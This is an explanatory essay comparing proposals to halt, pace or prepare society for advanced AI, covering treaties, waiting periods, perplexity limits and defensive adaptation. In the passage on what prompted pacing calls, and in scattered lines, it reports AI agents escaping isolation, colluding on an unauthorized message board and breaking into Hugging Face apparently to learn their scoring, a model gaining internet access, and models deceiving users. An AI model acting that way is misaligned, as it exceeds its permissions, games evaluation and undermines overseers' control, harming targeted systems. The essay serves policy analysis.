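Defining superintelligence has been a problem. A summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition could have outlawed Astra, a model OpenAI released the same day, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought might count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI on a par with people. When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill three weeks later, the definition covered systems that exceed human ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, as Fortune's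 *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports.

The bill may still cover existing models, because it also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that models already lied to their users despite their developers' efforts. The new department would have to decide how much deception to allow, and most of the bill's practical effect would depend on that decision.

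A law that binds only American companies would also gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to this. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

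### Is the danger in building it?

The argument for a halt starts from the claim that building or deploying superintelligence is dangerous, whoever does it. Scher and colleagues point out that developers train models instead of writing them line by line, so nobody can inspect a model's goals or set them by hand. Developers still fail at easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk unacceptable and note that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

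People who accept the danger can still object to a halt because it gives up the benefits AI would have brought. For a rough comparison, suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would immediately prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that a halt would remove a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The halt would save 800 million lives on average, but after about 13 years, the same number of people would have died whom superintelligence would have saved. At a 1% risk, the two numbers would be equal after 16 months.

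Real AI would save fewer people, which favors a longer halt, as does concern for future generations. A halt that removed only part of the risk would have to be shorter. Forgone benefits are therefore a weak objection to a pause of a few years but a serious one to a moratorium of several decades, at least for someone who puts the risk at a few percent. The draft treaty reduces these losses by leaving existing models running and allowing exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

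### Can safety research advance without stronger AI?

If alignment research can't advance during a halt, the halt only postpones the problem. Some failures appear only in capable models, so researchers can't study them until those models exist. Several companies also hope to hand alignment research over to AI, which would require models capable of doing it.

Scher and colleagues reply that any AI capable enough to solve the alignment problem may already be dangerous. Its users would also have to know that it was trying to help, or be able to get honest work out of it if it wasn't. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on automated alignment research, but it is weaker evidence that human researchers would succeed without it.

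Researchers would still have plenty to study in existing models, because nobody can yet explain why a model makes a particular choice. The draft allows some further training of these models, and its technical body can approve larger runs for safety evaluations. But safety research is hard to separate from capability research. For example, training models on human feedback began largely as safety research but also made chatbots useful enough to sell, so a strict research ban might have stopped it.

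The exit condition has a related weakness. A long record of aligning models of today's size would be encouraging, but it would not settle whether the same methods work on far more capable ones. Someone would eventually have to build a stronger system to find out.

### Can enough actors be bound?

The most obvious way to cheat on a halt is to run a secret project. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pact between the United States and China would hold for only a couple of years before the next-closest country caught up. So for a halt to last, every country capable of frontier AI development has to take part or be prevented from continuing.

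Their answer relies on bottlenecks in hardware and staff. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips. One company, TSMC, fabricates about 90% of the most advanced processors, and it depends on lithography machines from one other, ASML. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Detecting a hidden project is a separate problem, but there are few places to search for one.

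The politics are less favorable. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the Executive Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. Each could still use spies and satellites to monitor the other, and a refusal would be some evidence of a secret site, but not proof. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might come to fear a covert project so much that they abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. This could happen even if every country had complied.

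Enforcement could also lead to war, one of the dangers that relinquishment should reduce. The measures begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate to disrupting a violator's AI development, which might mean sabotage against a small country but could mean war with a nuclear power.

Some critics worry more about the power that a successful agreement would concentrate. It would track chips and researchers and give two governments control over a technology that everyone wants, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They recommend narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control. Their comparison is fair if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show that relinquishment would concentrate power less than standardization. Standardization also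 needs inspectors, but it doesn't leave two governments to decide when the rest of the world may resume development.

### Will a trigger come in time?

Governments rarely impose burdens this large in response to arguments alone, so most accounts of relinquishment include a warning shot, an alarming but survivable incident that prompts them to act. The swarm attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a partial test of this idea. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited the attack, and the nearly two weeks OpenAI took to discover the breach, as reasons for the bill announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The incident helped produce that bill and a public debate, but it did not change the president's view that AI is a race the United States must win.

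A project can also continue after the reason for starting it is gone. Joy recalled that the physicists at Los Alamos built the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first. After Germany surrendered, some of them suggested stopping. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, argued for continuing, and Joy suspected that the real reason was momentum, because the first test was so near.

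Scher and colleagues want to act before a trigger occurs, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and more chips spread to more places each year. They propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The best argument for an Off Switch is that governments not frightened enough to stop might still agree to count chips, which would leave them better prepared for the next incident.

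### Is there a safe way out?

Ending a halt could be dangerous because of a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up while training is on hold and allows a sudden jump when it resumes. If the trends in hardware prices and spending that Genewein and colleagues reported continued through a three-year halt, the available compute would grow 53-fold. Developers would normally scale up by that much in steps and could notice problems along the way, but after a halt they might do it in a single training run.

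This overstates the problem, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train frontier models on them. A treaty can reduce the problem further. The MIRI draft bans research into more efficient chips, which would remove most of the price improvement. That would leave about a 16-fold increase from higher spending over the same three years. The draft also lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production, and the Council could raise the training limit gradually instead of abolishing it. Hardware overhang is a strong objection to a pause that covers only training, but a much weaker one if the halt also covers chips.

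Existing chips are harder to deal with, since a country that quit the agreement could use them at once. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling them and the factories, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided that the longer warning was not clearly worth losing the useful work the chips do. That is probably right politically, because few governments would scrap their data centers. But it means the agreement could collapse much faster than it could end in an orderly way. After a collapse, rivals would restart the race with more hardware and less trust than before.

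### Precedents for stopping a technology

Joy cited biological weapons as a counterexample to the common objection that nobody can stop a technology. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969, and an international ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, followed in 1972. American officials had realized that such weapons take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so their own research could end up arming terrorists and hostile states. The same reasoning applies well to AI models, since anyone who steals the files can run them.

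The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have discovered the program sooner. Even so, the cheating did not ruin the countries that complied, because secret germ weapons gave Moscow no way to escape nuclear retaliation. A country that cheated on a superintelligence ban might gain a way to escape it.

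Human cloning is a more encouraging case. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries made it illegal to create a cloned baby. No one is known to have done so, even in the United States, which has no federal ban. Research on cloned embryos for stem cells continued, so this was the narrow kind of relinquishment that Kurzweil favored. Relinquishing cloned babies was also easy, since few people want a cloned child and most attempts to clone animals fail. The related taboo on editing the genes of babies lasted until 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke it. A court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not follow his example.

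The best precedent for ending a halt is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, or splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they replaced the moratorium with guidelines that matched precautions to risk and still prohibited the most dangerous work, such as cloning genes from highly pathogenic organisms. Laboratories could use weakened bacteria that would die outside the test tube, and regulators relaxed the rules as they gained experience. But the moratorium lasted less than a year and involved a small group of scientists, most of them on public grants. AI developers have invested far more money, and they have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria.

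The harder parts of the MIRI draft have precedents in arms control. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships, so countries have accepted limits below existing levels before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs.

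Joy thought that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work. A ban on AI development would be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons, whose tests leave detectable radioactivity, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Inspectors could partly solve this by requiring slow cables between chips, which would obstruct training but still allow inference, since with the methods of 2025 training needed much faster connections. AI is easier to control than biology in one respect, because a large data center that draws as much power as a town is harder to hide than a germ laboratory that fits in an ordinary building.

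The greatest difference from past arms treaties is how much failure the world could tolerate. The nuclear and biological treaties were worth having even though several countries evaded them, but Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The 1967 ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit has gone decades without a known breach, but countries had little to gain by breaking it, because missiles on the ground could already reach their targets. They would have much more to gain by breaking a ban on superintelligence. This record makes a halt of a few years easier to defend than a permanent ban, because the halt would have to hold only until safety research or a joint project was further along.

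## Slowing development without halting it

The leaders of the largest AI companies do not want a moratorium, but several now want to slow development. Under this approach, called pacing, developers would still build the models that a moratorium would forbid, but later. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

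In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls slowing AI development without halting it "flattening the curve" of AI progress. Leicht thinks a pause is a blunder if development later resumes from a worse position, whereas pacing lets governments speed up or slow down depending on how well institutions are coping. But on November 18, Leicht complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. Within two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had each proposed a mechanism for pacing.

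Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models fail in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the objection that safety research can't advance without stronger AI is now weaker, which also helps the case for a halt. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thinks companies can build it safely.

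### What prompted the calls

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. Amodei admits that the attack is easy to dismiss because it did little damage, but he argues that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them, since milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

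The break-in alone is a better argument for stronger containment than for slower progress. It supports pacing when combined with Amodei's other concern, the recent acceleration of AI progress. Faster progress leaves developers less time to find and fix a fault before they build a more capable model with the same fault.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Amodei published his first pacing essay on September 12, the week Coxon's warning drew wide attention. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya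 accused Amodei of arguing to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

### From narrow bans to a speed limit

Amodei sets out three steps in his first essay. First, companies let in embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

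ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how he ranks the possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. It would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release for cyber and biological risks, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

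This ranking is plausible because a government gives up little by agreeing not to help terrorists, but a speed limit restrains AI development, which might decide its competition with other countries. Unfortunately, only the speed limit would do much to slow an intelligence explosion. Tests before release can delay a product, but the company can use the unreleased model for its own research in the meantime.

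The second essay, published on November 30, proposes five principles for American law:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal use.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
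- A waiting period separates the completion of a much more capable model from its use in building the next one.
- Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying should not protect a company from lawsuits.

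The thresholds require someone to decide whether a model is safe enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says he would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge safety. Such a cap would need figures on how companies divide their compute, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has begun to provide some. It also covers how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents.

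### How a waiting period works

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During this wait, the company could not use the new model to improve future ones. If a company has to wait 90 days before using each model to help build its successor, it can complete the cycle at most about four times a year, however good the models become.

The wait would therefore matter most late in an intelligence explosion. If the first doubling of capability takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings would take just under 24 months. A 90-day wait between doublings would extend that to about 51 months, and a 14-day wait to about 28. The first doubling would still take twelve months, but each later one would come at least the full waiting period after the one before.

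This calculation is too generous because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. A real company would carry on with its older models. Lifland's forecasts, which are medians from wide distributions, give smaller delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
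| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The forecast for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

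### What the companies have done so far

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt. The exemption is sensible, since the wait is supposed to give that work time, but some safety research also makes models more capable, as training on human feedback did.

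In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI is six generations from escaping control, the waits would gain only 84 days. Häggström compares the policy to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is harsh, but 84 days is a high estimate, because it also assumes no progress during the waits.

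Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve alignment and protect the model's files from theft. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and it has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the model probably underestimates this a little. Both could be right. Six weeks is a long time to give up when American competitors are seldom more than a few months apart, but Anthropic's researchers will keep working while they wait, so the training run will start with better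 methods.

OpenAI has twice paused part of its AI development. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

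*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading company can stop for eleven days without waiting for its rivals, but it is weak evidence that the company would stop for six months, or without an alarming incident of its own.

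### Limits based on perplexity

Limits can apply to how capable a model may be, as well as to how soon a company may use it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

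OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick eight days earlier. A language model reads a text one fragment at a time and gives each possible next fragment a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over *N* fragments:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to picking between two equally likely options.

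OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in loss can therefore matter a great deal, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so it is difficult to choose a limit before somebody has crossed it.

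Perplexity has an advantage over compute, the measure that the MIRI draft treaty uses. Better algorithms gradually undermine a limit on compute, but if they make pretraining more effective, the improvement should appear as lower perplexity. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

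Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but raised three objections, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that the proposal omits reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

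The measure is also easy to manipulate, because a developer can change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Finally, companies facing a limit on pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

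The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are a convincing argument against using loss alone. But Pachocki proposed common limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more closely tied to the dangers than loss is but harder to measure, so a regulator would probably want loss as well.

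Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the companies' figures can't be compared. An outside evaluator could test every model on the same secret text, counting errors per character because companies divide text into fragments differently. Kaplan's post mentions outside evaluators, but The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either OpenAI essay.

### Does slowing down cost much advantage?

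Amodei's case for an international speed limit depends on the claim that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices relatively little strategic advantage. He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

An example shows when the claim is true. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China, measured in months of progress at the old, pre-acceleration rate. Now suppose American AI advances at four times that rate and Chinese AI at twice. After a year, the American lead would be 33 months. If the United States slowed to China's speed over that year, it would still be nine months ahead. If it slowed to the old rate while China kept its speed, China would end the year three months ahead.

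A country can pace its development without losing its existing lead, provided it still moves at least as fast as its rival. In this example, it gives up an additional 24 months of lead. That loss is small for a government that only wants to avoid falling behind but huge for one pursuing dominance, so part of the disagreement about pacing is about which goal to pursue.

The missile comparison has the same weakness. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more missiles, so it gives up little by accepting a cap. But nobody has identified a level of AI capability beyond which more would stop being useful in a conflict. And if a modest lead can grow into a decisive one, neither side can be sure that a cap preserves the balance.

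If China doesn't participate, a longer delay would use up more of the American lead. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Lifland's figures suggest that a 14-day wait would use up no more than a month of that. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days could use up 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work, or about 30% to 80% of the lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers rely on copying American advances, because they would slow down too.

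These numbers support Amodei's claim if the delay is short. But the extra year or two he hopes for is at least as long as the American lead. He wants tighter export controls on chips to hold China back, and a longer delay would depend heavily on them unless China also agreed to slow down.

### How many years would safety take?

Lifland mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much time is enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead is far too short for that, so China would probably have to take part.

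Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. These are Plans A and B of the AI Futures Project.

Nobody can settle this disagreement yet, since it depends on how hard alignment is. METR's reviews slightly support Lifland's view, because they attribute the low risk from current models mainly to limits on the models' capabilities, and those limits are disappearing. But Lifland's conclusion depends on wanting the risk to be very small. For someone who would accept a moderate reduction, even a few extra months are useful, especially if developers use them to work on known faults. However, the delays that one country could take alone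 without giving up too much are probably much too short to make superintelligence safe.

### Competition, profit and the White House

Any company could slow down alone, but it would lose customers and staff to rivals that did not. As in Gan's model, a slowdown by one company would also achieve much less than an industry-wide limit. Amodei will not adopt the 60-to-90-day wait alone, and Häggström thinks this refusal is indefensible for a company that might be on course to destroy the world. Agreements between the companies could solve both problems, but Amodei warns that some of the most useful ones are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

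Investors could also object. ABC News reported in September that both companies were heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and Parekh reports that they rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay and the 14-day wait. This is weak evidence that investors would accept slower development, because it covers only one morning and they may have agreed with Lifland that the delay was small.

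The Trump administration is a larger obstacle. Parekh writes that it called the September appeal a hoax, and it does not want to lose the American edge over China. It has accepted some of the less demanding ideas, including outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither of these limits the speed of development.

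The public is more sympathetic to slowing down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said it was. That is useful support for a politician who wants to limit the pace of development, but it doesn't establish how many of those adults would still want a limit if China refused to slow down.

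## Immunization: preparing society to withstand harmful AI

Supporters of immunization expect dangerous AI to reach many people despite moratoriums and pacing, so they rely on defenses such as software with fewer flaws, buildings in which viruses don't spread easily, and backups for the power grid. Joy dismissed such "shields" in 2000 because he thought nobody could build them in time, but supporters hope that AI will help build them faster.

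### Three related ideas

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. For example, a drug that works against many viruses is far more useful if it arrives before a cheap machine for making viruses than after. Bostrom's idea doesn't specify who should control the technology, so a secretive government could follow it as well as an open-source community could.

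Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, cares who controls defensive technology. His *d/acc* (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and explains the phrase by describing what goes wrong when one part is missing. If people accelerate technology without favoring defense, attackers may gain the advantage, and whoever offers protection from them may stay in charge permanently. If defense is centralized, nobody is protected from those who control it. If people defend themselves by slowing technology down, they lose its benefits and whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin would therefore choose a cheap virus detector that anyone can carry over a state that watches everyone for signs of bioterrorism, although both are defensive.

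Societal adaptation includes laws, training and compensation as well as technology. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define it as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked.

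Some measures fit one of these ideas but not another. Withholding a model that can design viruses until vaccines are ready is differential development but not adaptation, because it changes which AI capabilities people can access. Rerunning a manipulated election is adaptation but not differential development, because it needs no new technology. A secret surveillance network that catches bioterrorists could count as both differential development and adaptation, but it would be the opposite of d/acc.

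### The delay before a capability spreads

The best AI models cost more to train each year, but the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly. Trends reported by Genewein and colleagues imply that better algorithms and cheaper computing together cut that cost by a factor of about 4.5 a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million three years later. Bernardi and colleagues give an example of a slower decline. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

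In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner concludes that governments can keep track of frontier AI development, which needs enormous computing clusters, but cannot withhold a given level of capability forever. She compares this to a world in which building an atomic bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

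Toner calls the delay between frontier and widespread capability an "adaptation buffer". It works roughly like this:

1. A frontier model gains a dangerous ability, and its developer or an outside tester notices.
2. The developer limits access to the model, and defenders start preparing.
3. Other developers catch up, and one of them releases a model that anyone can download.
4. Users strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

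Better forecasting lets defenders start preparing before a dangerous model exists, and modest restrictions on access give them more time by delaying its spread. If the model is stolen, that preparation time can end immediately.

The lag between the best closed models and comparable downloadable ones is now short. Epoch AI found that it has averaged four months in general capability since January 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in hacking skills was 6 to 7 months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put that gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three simulated networks, a model anyone could download by November matched one that Anthropic had introduced in June. Running such a model still takes expensive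 hardware, so a state may be able to exploit it well before a lone criminal with a laptop can.

Bernardi and colleagues group the measures defenders can take in the available time by the stage of an attack at which they act. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, defense stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage when it succeeds.

### From a software flaw to a patched hospital

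Suppose a developer finds that its new model can discover flaws that would let an intruder take over hospital computers. The developer gives early access to the people who maintain the affected software, and the model searches their code and demonstrates a flaw. A maintainer confirms the flaw, repairs it, tests the repair and publishes an update, which every hospital then has to install. Meanwhile, police can pursue the gangs most likely to attack (avoidance), and hospitals can keep backups and paper procedures in case the update comes too late (remedy).

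Suppose the update is ready after two months, and half of the remaining hospitals install it in each month after that. If attackers get a comparable model after six months, about 6% of hospitals are still exposed, compared with half if they get it after three. Publishing the update also starts a second race, between hospitals installing it and attackers comparing the old and new code to locate the flaw.

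AI speeds up the search for software flaws more than it helps hospitals fix them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that a wave of serious flaws disclosed in October 2026 had strained emergency responders, though Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hopeful precedent. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because software makers have better access to their own systems than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that things were worse in the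 internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The comparison between fuzzers and AI agents is also imperfect, because a skilled person must still turn the fault a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out the intrusion themselves.

### Why a pathogen is harder

Vaccinating people is harder than patching software. A patch can be copied for almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to billions of people. Deaths are also irreversible, whereas a hospital can restore lost records from a backup.

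An attacker also needs materials, specialized equipment and hands-on skill to make a biological weapon, so defenders can interrupt the work at several points without intervening on the AI itself. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Other defenses reduce the spread of any airborne disease, including new ones. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, instant detection of infections threefold, and a better-prepared immune system 1.5-fold, which multiplies to an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so these measures would bring that number down to one or less, and outbreaks would tend to die out.

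The multiplication assumes that everyone adopts all three. If half of transmission happened in places without better air, the air measures would cut the total by a factor of only 1.6. The combined reduction would be about sevenfold, and measles would still spread. Refitting most of the world's buildings would take years, so a buffer of a few months is far too short unless the work has started long before.

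### The argument for immunization

The strategy depends on four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Access controls will fail.** Some developers release models without safeguards, users can cheaply remove the safeguards on others, and thieves may steal the rest. Frontier training still needs thousands of advanced chips, so Kapoor and Narayanan go too far when they add that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Toner makes the more defensible claim that controls can work for months or perhaps a few years, but not indefinitely. Immunization needs that time, so its supporters have reason to want some restrictions on access, but also to keep them narrow. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

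**Concentrated power is itself a major danger.** Buterin worries that if one AI dominated the world and turned out to be misaligned, there would be no way to counter it. This is a good argument against a single winner, but avoiding one doesn't require giving everybody the strongest models. Ten governments and companies could check one another without publishing their models.

Defenders surely have more resources in total than criminals and terrorists. But an attacker can pick the weakest target, and Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. It is also doubtful that defenders have more resources when the attacker is a major state.

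**Takeoff is gradual enough.** Toner writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Buterin, the best-known advocate of immunization, calls short timelines the most compelling objection to d/acc. If liability laws proved too weak, he would support fitting industrial AI chips with a mechanism, similar to MIRI's Off Switch, that stops them unless three international bodies sign an authorization every week. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

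### The "normal technology" view

In the influential paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually. They regard it as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects arrive slowly because organizations have to build products, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators. They expect people to remain in control of important decisions. They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience and reject nonproliferation, which they think creates single points of failure. If most applications rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes them all, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s left many computers exposed to the same worms.

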